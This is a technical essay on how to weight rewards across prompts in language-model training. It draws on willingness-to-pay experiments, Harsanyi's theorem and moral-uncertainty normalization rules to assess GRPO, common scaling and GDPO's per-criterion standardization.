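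Two studies used this procedure for language models without collecting the money. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models they had just used. The average bids ranked the models in the same order as the ratings did, and a person's highest bid and highest rating went to the same model 72.3% of the time. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) offered people a notional \$15 to bid for AI-written text, and describes the bids as "hypothetical or weakly incentivized". The agreement in *PRISM-X* suggests that hypothetical bids track preference, but it doesn't suggest that a \$4 bid reflects twice the value of a \$2 bid.

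*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses range from stable preferences to answers with no underlying preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Answers of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the paper tested models only on the "much better" pairs. This instability is a problem for any method that learns from people, but measuring willingness to pay may reduce its effect, because a labeler who barely prefers one response will presumably offer little for it.

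### Wealth and the value of a dollar

A rich person may offer \$20 for an improvement that a poor person values just as much but would pay only \$2 for. Without a correction, training would give more weight to the prompts that rich labelers happened to see.

If an improvement adds $\Delta$ to a person's utility and an extra dollar adds $\lambda$, they will pay about $\Delta/\lambda$ for the improvement, as long as the payment is small. Their wealth affects $\lambda$, so it distorts all of their small payments by the same factor and leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

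Large payments distort the ratios too, because each further dollar is harder to give up. Suppose someone has \$100 and their utility from money is its logarithm. The most they would pay for an improvement of size $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\log 100-\log(100-w)=\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=100\,(1-e^{-\Delta}).$$

A person might pay \$9.52 for an improvement of size 0.1 and \$63.21 for one of size 1, which is only 6.6 times as much for ten times the benefit. They might also never pay more than \$100, however large the improvement. Willingness to pay would then understate the highest stakes, such as dangerous medical advice, which are the most important to get right.

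### Normalization between raters

Whitfill and Slocum make labelers comparable by dividing each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation. This removes the effect of differences in wealth as long as the payments are small. It also puts labelers who stated dollar amounts on the same scale as those who valued improvements relative to a reference improvement fixed at 1.

They justify the division by their theorem on rescaling rewards, but that theorem requires a single constant for all prompts, and they use a different one for each labeler. Only one labeler valued each pair in the training data, so each labeler's constant rescales the rewards only on the prompts that labeler saw. If one person had judged medical questions with payments that varied by about \$10, and another had judged thank-you notes with payments that varied by about \$1, the division would make the two sets equally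 important.

Random assignment would largely prevent this. Five labelers made over 25,000 judgments, so each saw about 5,000 pairs on average, and random samples of that size would contain similar stakes. A difference in spread would then mostly reflect how each person uses money. The method would still assume that one standard deviation of payments is worth the same for every labeler, just as GRPO assumes that one standard deviation of reward is worth the same on every prompt. But the assumption distorts the results much less here, because thousands of prompts share each divisor and keep their weights relative to one another.

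A common unit also can't resolve disagreement about which response is better. Labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged. Averaging their payments would require deciding whose preferences should count and how much. Whitfill and Slocum avoid that decision by treating the developer's preference as the target.

### Cheaper measures of strength

Several groups ask raters how much better a response is without mentioning money. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let raters call a response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and multiplied each pair's training loss by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the same weighting.

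The weights themselves are a guess. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that uses 1, 3 and 10 instead, so a "much better" response counts as much as ten slight improvements rather than three. Raters also disagree about the grades. In Wang and colleagues' raw data, agreement on which response was better and by how much was only moderate, at 0.489 where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 only after they removed outlying ratings and pairs without a clear preference.

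*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns how large a reward gap has to be before raters move from one grade to the next, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. The method's best version had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of model and dataset. But the thresholds are the same for every prompt, so the method assumes that "much better" describes an equally large improvement everywhere. A rater could reasonably call both the corrected letter and the safe medical advice much better than their alternatives.

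Khorasani and colleagues let the scale vary by prompt and prove when the data can determine it. The developer has to know how large some improvements are in a fixed unit, and it must be impossible to reproduce those sizes by giving each response a single score. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by a margin of 1, no set of scores fits, because the first two margins imply that A beats C by 2. This mismatch reveals the scale. A single comparison can never determine it, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, so they estimate the scale from features of the prompt. They don't interpret it as importance, since it may reflect unclear instructions, difficulty or errors in the models used to estimate it.

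*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also weight labels, but by how likely they are to be correct rather than by how much the improvement matters. The label on an obvious spelling error is almost certainly correct, so it would keep its full weight even if the error mattered little.

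*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared three signals of preference strength on the same data. Using agreement among four raters improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry method. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and the time raters took to answer worked poorly. These results are weak evidence against asking people how strongly they feel, because the benchmark tests whether a reward model identifies the better response, and a model can do that well without knowing which prompts matter most. Agreement among raters also measures how reliably people choose, so it would again rank the spelling error alongside the dangerous medical advice.

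## Harsanyi's theorem and the rules proposed for its missing weights

Standardization, a common scale and willingness to pay weight prompts differently, so choosing among them requires some idea of what could justify a set of weights. Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which an overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual values. It doesn't specify the weights, and economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing them.

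### A weighted sum with unknown weights

The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The social ranking of the lotteries satisfies them too.
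- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent as well.

The axioms require a ranking to be complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps. They also require that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their order. Given these axioms, a utility function $u_i$ represents person $i$'s ranking by its expected value, and a function $W$ does the same for society. The conclusion, as Mongin (1994) states it, is that social utility is an affine function of individual utilities:

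$$W=\sum_i a_i\,u_i+b.$$

By the third premise, $W$ depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. The coin-toss argument given earlier for a shared reward scale then shows that $W$ must be a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi's original premise concerned only unanimous indifference. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses a stronger premise, under which a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This makes every weight positive but doesn't otherwise restrict the weights. An observer who counts Alice's utility ten times as much as Bob's satisfies all the premises, as does one who counts the two equally. We can even write the first observer's ranking with a weight of 1 for each person if we multiply Alice's utility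 function by ten.

Greaves therefore accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Later theorems get equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. But such a swap is well defined only if the two utilities already share a unit.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised another objection, that these utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose Alice is indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. The square root of well-being then represents her preferences, because $\sqrt{25}=5$ is halfway between $\sqrt0$ and $\sqrt{100}$. If everyone is like her, Harsanyi's sum is a sum of square roots of well-being, which favours the badly off, whereas a utilitarian would add up well-being itself.

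Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no exact numerical scale, so Harsanyi was giving it one, not confusing two quantities. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead start from an independent utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, and prove that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted variant of the same sum. Neither reply determines the weights.

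The objection also applies to graders. A mark of 0.5 may be worth more or less to a developer than an even chance of 0 or 1. Rescaling can't correct this, because multiplying all the marks on a prompt by the same number leaves the middle mark halfway between the other two.

### Prompts as states of the world

Any ranking of models that satisfies the expected-utility axioms orders them by total expected reward over all prompts, for some reward function $r$. This is Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem A.1, the language-model counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem.

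Whitfill and Slocum prove this by treating the choice of a model as a choice under uncertainty. Decision theorists describe an action by what it leads to in each state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. Here the prompts are the states, the responses are the outcomes, and a model is an action that gives a lottery over responses for each prompt. The sum then follows from a standard result on actions of this kind.

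Harsanyi had to assume that society respects unanimous preferences, but for prompts the corresponding condition follows from the axioms. Whitfill and Slocum define a developer's preference on one prompt by comparing two models that differ only there. Under the axioms, that preference doesn't depend on what the models do elsewhere. If model A is at least as good as model B on every prompt, we can turn B into A one prompt at a time without making it worse.

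Decision theorists also know of an ambiguity in sums like this. Someone who won't pay much for an umbrella may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet, and the choice alone can't show which. The probability of rain and the value of staying dry affect the choice only through their product. For prompts, we can similarly write

$$r(x,y)=q(x)\,v(x,y),$$

where $q(x)$ is how often the prompt occurs and $v(x,y)$ is how good the response is when it does. This is why drawing a prompt twice as often has the same expected effect as doubling its rewards.

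Under GRPO, the weight on a gain in reward is $q(x)/\sigma_x$. If spelling questions make up 10% of the data and medical questions 1%, with equal spreads, a gain on all the spelling questions counts ten times as much as the same gain on all the medical ones. This may be what the developer wants if users ask about spelling ten times as often. But if the data contains more spelling questions only because they were easier to collect, the tenfold weight needs another justification. Justifying a way of scaling rewards therefore also requires justifying the data mix.

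Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. Whitfill and Slocum reject as implausible the corresponding assumption that an outcome has the same value on every prompt. They are clearly right if the outcomes are whole responses, since a good answer to one question is useless for another. The assumption is more reasonable if the only outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect". A developer who values a correct answer equally on every prompt can skip dividing binary rewards by their standard deviation and set the weights through the data mix alone.

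The philosopher John Broome treats the gap in Harsanyi's theorem as less of a problem. As Nebel explains, Broome thinks we compare benefits to different people by judging which benefit counts for more. On this view, we don't need to measure the units first and then choose the weights. That works well for a developer who can say which of two models is better overall, but not for one who has no view and wants a rule to supply it.

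### Giving everyone the same range

The simplest such rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

$$\tilde u_i(o)=\frac{u_i(o)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}.$$

Economists call this the zero-one rule. They use the term "relative utilitarianism" for maximizing the sum of the rescaled utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of the conditions Kenneth Arrow used to show that no voting rule is fully satisfactory.

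The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. According to the forum post *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, his argument requires utilities with an upper and a lower bound, so that we can measure how far up their own scale each person is. Without bounds, everyone is infinitely far from the top and the bottom, so a person's position doesn't show how well their preferences are satisfied.

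Hausman did not recommend the rule for social policy. According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he considered it unfair and concluded that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub rejects Hausman's claim that no other comparison is possible.

Ted Lockhart proposed a similar rule in 2000 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person has some credence, or degree of belief, in each theory, and each theory assigns every available action a choice-worthiness, the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it. Lockhart's rule gives every theory's best available action the same choice-worthiness, and does likewise for every theory's worst. The person then picks the action with the highest average choice-worthiness, weighted by credence. Lockhart compared this to an election, where votes count equally however strongly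 the voters feel.

Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of best and worst is arbitrary, since one could instead equalize the distance from the average option to the best one, or from the worst to the average. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord reply that these alternatives treat mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory gives four options the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, and another gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The second theory reverses the first's ranking but keeps the differences between options the same size. Yet the distance from average to best is 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second, so equalizing it makes the first theory's differences count three times as much. Equalizing the distance from worst to average does the reverse.

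### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge scaling rules by the principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which someone has equal credence should have equal influence on that person's decisions. They argue that range normalization violates this principle when one theory sorts actions into only two classes.

In one example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory on which value is bounded between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one.

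If a happy life counts as +1 and a life of agony as −1, the utilitarian range is roughly 20 billion, and saving a family of four accounts for only $2\times10^{-10}$ of it. The expected loss from lying is then $0.01\times1$, about 50 million times the expected gain. Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose normalizing the variance instead. A theory that divides all options equally between two classes has a range of two standard deviations. On the utilitarian theory, most options are close in value, so the extremes are many standard deviations apart. If one standard deviation were 100 lives, saving four lives would be worth 0.04 standard deviations. Sophie should then lie, because the expected gain from lying would be about 0.04 and the expected loss 0.02.

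The two rules can give different results even in a small example without such extremes. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and has four options. The last two rows show the sum of each option's values after dividing each theory's values by their range or their standard deviation.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on theory 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value on theory 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
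| Total, equal ranges | **1.10** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Total, equal variances | 2.25 | **2.54** | 2.00 | 1.27 |

For theories 1 and 2, the ranges are 1 and 10, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 3.94. Theory 2's divisor is therefore ten times theory 1's under range normalization, but only about eight times theory 1's under variance normalization. This difference is enough to change the best option from A to B.

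For binary rewards, this disagreement is the same as the one between Dr. GRPO and GRPO. Every group that contains both correct and incorrect responses has a range of 1, so dividing by the range leaves only mean-centring, as in Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives GRPO.

### Two arguments for variance

The first formal argument for variance starts with a theory that values all options equally. Such a theory can't affect any decision, so it has no say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose measuring any other theory's say by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory. If a theory gives $n$ options the values $v_1,\dots,v_n$, an indifferent theory gives them all the same value $a$, and the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two is

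$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n (v_i-a)^2}.$$

This is smallest when $a$ is the mean, where it equals $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation. Giving theories equal say then means giving them equal variance.

Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences $|v_i-a|$, the best $a$ is the median, and equal say requires equal mean absolute deviations from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the best $a$ is halfway between the extremes, and equal say requires equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find Euclidean distance more natural because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

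Their second argument uses voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election. Suppose we don't know how much credence the person deciding has in the various theories, and we add a small credence $\varepsilon$ in one theory. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value between two options on that theory. The addition shifts the overall comparison between the options by about $\varepsilon\Delta$, so it changes the decision only if they were already that close. The chance of this is about $c\,\varepsilon\Delta$, where $c$ measures how likely near-ties are. When the decision does change, the improvement is worth $\Delta$ on the theory's own scale, so the expected gain is

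$$c\,\varepsilon\,\Delta^2.$$

The average of $\Delta^2$ over random pairs of options is twice the variance. A small increase in credence is therefore worth the same for every theory exactly when the variances are equal. The proof assumes that, before we know the credences, all options are equally likely to rank highest, and that whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are.

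If we count only how often the extra credence changes a decision, not how much the change is worth, the relevant quantity is $\Delta$ instead of $\Delta^2$. Equal say then means an equal mean absolute difference between options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to include how much the decision improves, which again favours variance.

These choices greatly affect training. The table applies each version of equal say to binary rewards in large groups, where $p$ is the success rate.

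| What each prompt has equally | Divisor | Weight on a gain at $p=0.05$ relative to $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 2.3 |
| Mean absolute difference | $2p(1-p)$ | 5.3 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | $\min(p,1-p)$ | 10 |

So a developer who accepts that prompts should have equal say still has to choose among very different training rules. The third row, for example, is equivalent to dividing by the variance. GRPO's rule follows only if distance is Euclidean or if voting power accounts for the size of the improvement.

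### Can one be unfair to a theory?

Sepielli objected that we owe fairness to people, not to theories such as Kantianism, so if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the strength of this objection depends on the purpose of normalization. If the purpose is to find out how the theories really compare, equal say may be irrelevant, though they disagree among themselves about this. Normalization could also be meant to prevent fanaticism, where a theory that someone considers almost certainly false determines all their decisions because its stakes are enormous. Or there may be no fact about how two theories compare, and normalization could give a person who still has to act a scale that favours neither.

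Both replies are weaker for prompts. A prompt can be fanatical, for example if its scoring program has no upper limit and its rewards swamp all others, but a developer can cap those rewards without equalizing every other prompt. The reply that there is no fact to discover fails for any developer whose preferences over models satisfy the axioms of Theorem A.1, because those preferences already imply how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a gain on another.

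### Copies of an option

The online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, defends range normalization because exact copies of an option don't affect it. Copies do affect variance normalization, sometimes perversely. In the example above, B wins under variance normalization. Adding two exact copies of B changes the standard deviations to 0.47 and 4.28 and the totals to 2.35 for A and 2.34 for B, so B loses to A only because it was duplicated.

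Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by weighting the options. If someone redescribes one option as two, the two share the original weight and the variance doesn't change. The weights come from the person's prior, meaning the probabilities they assign, before any evidence, to facing each option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues decided against using current beliefs because the scales would then shift whenever the person learned something or made a decision.

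GRPO's scales do shift in this way, because the spread of rewards changes as the model learns. But two wordings of the same answer share that answer's probability, so counting them separately makes no difference in a large group.

### Worse on every theory

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that these rules can lead someone to follow a plan that is worse according to every theory they take seriously. Suppose you have equal credence in theories $T_1$ and $T_2$ and are about to read a new argument that will support one of them. Whichever it supports, your credence in that theory will rise to 0.6. You will then choose between going up and going down, with these values:

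| News | Choice | Value on $T_1$ | Value on $T_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports $T_1$ | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Supports $T_2$ | Up | 1 | 5 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, range and variance normalization both make the difference between up and down equally large on each theory. The theory with more credence therefore wins, and you go up whatever the news. If $T_1$ is true, the news supports it with probability 0.6, so the expected value of always going up is

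$$0.6\times5+0.4\times1=3.4.$$

Always going down would give 4. The same calculation holds if $T_2$ is true, so you follow the worse plan on either theory. This happens because going up gains 1 on one theory and loses 3 on the other, and normalization removes that difference in size. Gustafsson also gives a more complex case in which the stakes don't depend on the news.

One reply is to choose the best plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no reason why plans made at one particular time should bind all later choices.

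Another is to normalize over all the options a person might ever face, using the prior described above, so that the scales don't change when the person learns something new. Gustafsson objects that what you should do now shouldn't depend on probabilities you held in the past, and he agrees with the economist Marcus Pivato that the prior is an ad hoc addition. He also points out that the prior handles one option described as two, but not the addition of a new option that is just as good as an existing one. These objections make the prior look poorly motivated, but they don't show that someone who uses fixed scales would follow the worse plan.

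Gustafsson concludes that any fixed exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one, avoids the problem. With a fixed rate, the person maximizes a single weighted sum, and a plan that is worse than another according to every theory can't have the higher sum.

Something similar could happen in training with dense rewards. Suppose an update raises the average reward on one prompt by 0.01, where the spread is 0.1, and lowers it on another by 0.03, where the spread is 0.4. After dividing by the spreads, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 0.075, so the update counts as an improvement. If the spreads later swap, an update that lowers the first prompt's average by 0.03 and raises the second's by 0.01 also counts as an improvement. After both updates, each prompt's average reward is 0.02 lower than before. Neither update would count as an improvement under mean-centring or common scaling, because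 both keep the exchange rate between prompts fixed at one to one.

This is possible, but no one has shown it in a GRPO run. It can't happen with binary rewards and large groups, at least if the steps are small and follow the expected update. Each step then raises the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, which can't rise if every success rate $p$ falls.

### Whether a prompt has a claim to equal say

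The interests at stake in a prompt belong to the user who wrote it. A developer might reasonably think that all users have an equal claim to a helpful model, but this would justify giving each user equal say, which per-prompt standardization doesn't do. If one person asks about a drug dose and then asks for help with a thank-you note, treating that person equally means using one scale for both requests, so that the dose question can count for more. Giving each prompt equal say would also give a user who sends a hundred prompts a hundred times the influence of a user who sends one.

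A better argument for dividing by the spread concerns how much each prompt could gain from a small change to the model. Suppose a change multiplies the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt by $1+h(y)$, where $h$ averages zero. The KL divergence from the old probabilities is then about $D=\tfrac12\mathbb E[h^2]$, and the gain in expected reward is the covariance of $h$ and $r$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

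$$\Delta J_x=\operatorname{Cov}(h,r)\le\sigma_x\sqrt{2D}.$$

The spread therefore measures the largest gain in reward available from a given small change in the response probabilities. Dividing by it makes that largest gain the same on every prompt, which is one natural way to define equal influence on training. But a developer has no reason to value these gains equally if the best available improvement to a thank-you note hardly matters and the best one to a drug dose could save a life.

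The comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggest using a resource as the common unit, for example by giving a dollar the same value under every theory. A dollar may be worth almost nothing under some theories, so one commenter recommends a broad basket of resources instead. For a developer comparing prompts, the obvious resource is success on other prompts.

Suppose a developer is indifferent between raising the success rate on medical questions from 80% to 81% and raising it on thank-you notes from 50% to 60%. Theorem A.1 then implies that a correct medical answer is worth ten times as much as a good thank-you note, if the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The developer values the two improvements equally, but GRPO's objective increases by 0.025 for the medical improvement and 0.201 for the thank-you notes, so it gives the second about eight times as much weight.

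If the developer sorts the prompts into ten kinds and treats all prompts of one kind alike, nine such comparisons determine all the relative weights. Further comparisons would test whether the answers are consistent. A developer whose answers contradict each other, or who can't answer, has a better reason to fall back on equal say, but would still have to choose a version of it.

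## Normalizing within each situation or across all of them

A developer who accepts variance as the measure of equal say still has to decide which options the variance covers. Narrow normalization sets the scale within each situation, using only the options available there. Broad normalization sets it once, over all the situations a person might face. Lockhart's rule is narrow because it gives every theory the same value for its best action, and the same value for its worst, within a single situation. The broad version in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* averages a theory's variance over all the sets of options someone might face, weighted by the prior probability of facing each one.

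Per-prompt standardization is narrow because each prompt is a decision situation, the sampled responses are its options, and GRPO scales each group's rewards only by that group's own spread. Common scaling is broad because it uses the same scale across prompts, at least when batches are large and well mixed.

Supporters of variance normalization disagree about which form to use. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reject narrow scales. But in *Moral Uncertainty*, a book published the same year, MacAskill and Ord, writing with Bykvist, tentatively prefer the narrow form of the method, which they call variance voting.

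### Stakes and cycles

The main objection to narrow scales is that, under them, a theory can't count one situation as more important than another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a lie that matters little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian.

Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in Kantianism. Telling a white lie would gain 1 under utilitarianism and lose 50 under Kantianism. In another situation, breaking a minor promise to help a stranger would gain 50 under utilitarianism and lose 1 under Kantianism. A narrow method makes all four differences the same size, so the person follows utilitarianism both times. A broad method can leave the numbers as they are, because both theories have the same average variance over the two situations. The person then refuses to lie, since $0.4\times50$ exceeds $0.6\times1$, but helps the stranger.

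The other objection is that narrow methods can produce cycles. The proof uses three theories and three options:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method based on a statistic such as the range or variance makes the difference between them equally large on each theory, so the option favored by the theories with more total credence wins.

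- Between A and B, theories R and T favour B, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between B and C, theories R and S favour C, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between C and A, theories S and T favour A, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The person chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. A broad scale produces no cycle. The three theories have equal variance over the three options, so one can add up the values in the table, weighted by credence, to get 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. The two methods disagree about A and C because C is better by 2 on theory R, whereas A is better by only 1 on each of S and T, and narrow normalization removes that difference in size.

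With all three options available, a narrow method also chooses C, but it switches to A if B is removed, even though it wasn't going to choose B. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and say that someone could reasonably prefer a broad method because of it. They consider two reasons to worry about it and find neither convincing. One is that a person with cyclic preferences might pay a little for each swap from A to B to C and back to A, ending up where they started with less money. They cite recent work arguing that such people can't be exploited this way. The other is that voters can profit from misreporting their preferences under such a rule, but moral theories don't report anything.

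They answer the objection about stakes by saying that they use variance voting only for theories with no common unit. There is no fact about whether a situation has higher stakes on one such theory than on another, so a narrow scale can't misrepresent how the stakes compare.

MacAskill and colleagues' positive case for narrow methods is mostly practical. To use a broad scale, a person has to know roughly where an option ranks among all possible options, and people rarely do. A narrow scale requires only the options at hand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree that narrow methods are easier to use, but they want to know which choice is correct, not which procedure people should follow. MacAskill and colleagues also think narrow methods cope better with theories that can't compare some options, a problem that doesn't arise for graders that give every response a number.

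### One reward over many prompts

The objection about stakes applies directly to a reward function that covers many prompts, but the reply to it mostly doesn't. The reply is that stakes aren't comparable *between* theories. Stakes are comparable within one theory, because a complete theory places all its options, in every situation, on one interval scale. A reward function that uses its scale consistently resembles a single theory. If its reward gap is ten times as large on one prompt as on another, that difference is meaningful, and per-prompt standardization erases the difference. If a grader uses a different scale on each prompt, the prompts are more like separate theories without a common unit, and the reply becomes relevant.

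When there is only one value function, narrow normalization is more harmful in training than in ethics. A person who is certain of one moral theory can rescale its values in each situation and still choose the same actions, because each choice is separate. In training, prompts share parameters, so rescaling one prompt's rewards can change the responses to others.

The cycle doesn't arise with a single reward. Standardization keeps the responses to a prompt in the same order, and a cycle requires several value functions that rank the options differently.

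The practical argument for narrow scales is also weaker in training. A person facing a moral choice can't survey all possible options, but a developer can sample responses to thousands of prompts and estimate the average variance from one large batch. With a single reward, normalizing by that average amounts to common scaling.

### Several criteria for each response

Many developers score each response on several criteria, such as correctness and length. This setup exactly parallels variance voting. The criteria correspond to theories, their weights correspond to credences, and all the criteria evaluate the same responses.

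Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose standardizing each criterion before adding them up. If $r_{k,i}$ is the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$, and $m_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that criterion's mean and spread within the group, the combined advantage is

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-m_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

This is narrow variance voting with weights $w_k$. GDPO then standardizes these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

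The usual alternative is to add up the raw scores and let GRPO standardize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues object that this gives different results the same advantage. Suppose two responses are scored on two binary criteria, and one response fails both. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of +1 whether it meets one criterion or both, while GDPO gives it +1 for one and +2 for both.

Mean-centring also distinguishes these cases, with advantages of 0.5 and 1. Liu, Dong and colleagues reply that GDPO produces more distinct sets of advantages as the number of responses or criteria grows, but that is an improvement only if the differences reflect something the developer cares about. In one of their examples, two of three responses meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives no signal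 either, although they write that its advantages would be non-zero. The standardized scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first criterion and the opposite on the second, so they cancel when added.

When scores are on different scales, GDPO can even change how the responses rank. In this example, correctness is scored 0 or 1, style is scored out of ten, and both criteria have weight 1.

| Response | Correct | Style | Raw total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage (before batch step) |
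|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 5 | 6 | −0.30 | 0.37 |
| X | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| Y | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1.51 | −2.26 |

GRPO scores the correct response X and the incorrect response Y equally because their totals are equal. GDPO ranks X far above Y, and even ranks the correct but clumsy W above Y. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that standardizing the total always loses such trade-offs between criteria, while standardizing each criterion generally preserves them.

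These rankings depend on how many style points a correct answer is worth, and GDPO calculates that number from the spreads within the group. Here the spreads are 0.5 for correctness and 1.58 for style, so a correct answer is worth 3.2 style points. On a prompt where both spreads were 0.5, it would be worth one. A scale shared across prompts would also make the criteria comparable, but a correct answer would be worth the same number of style points on every prompt.

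GDPO also doesn't give all prompts equal weight. With two equally weighted criteria that both vary, the combined advantages have a spread of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$ before the batch step, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the criteria in that group. The spread is 2 if the criteria agree perfectly, 1.41 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are exact opposites. Prompts on which the criteria agree so have more influence, though those prompts may not be more important. *CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects the final batch step for correlated criteria, but it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so the balance between prompts doesn't change.

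### How several criteria bring back the cycle

With graded criteria, GDPO can reproduce the three-theory cycle. Suppose three criteria have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and score the responses A, B and C as theories R, S and T do. If the model has narrowed its answers to A and C, each criterion's spread is proportional to the gap between its scores for those two responses. Dividing by the spread cancels the size of that gap, and training favours A. For the same reason, training favours B over A and C over B when only those two responses remain. It may therefore never settle on one response, whereas with a fixed divisor for each criterion it would always favour C.

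This is a consequence of the formula, not something Liu, Dong and colleagues observed. It also requires criteria with more than two levels. With binary criteria and large groups, GDPO in effect maximizes

$$\sum_k w_k\cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$$

on each prompt, where $p_k$ is the probability of meeting criterion $k$. Training that climbs a fixed objective in small steps can't go round in circles. But the weight on a criterion still rises as the model comes close to always meeting it, just as it does with a single binary reward.

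### Evidence on GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the total | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Mean-centring only, on the total | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The failure without division makes sense because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. GRPO probably avoids this failure because in some groups all the responses are equally correct. Their rewards then differ only because of format, and dividing by the spread turns that difference into a full-sized advantage.

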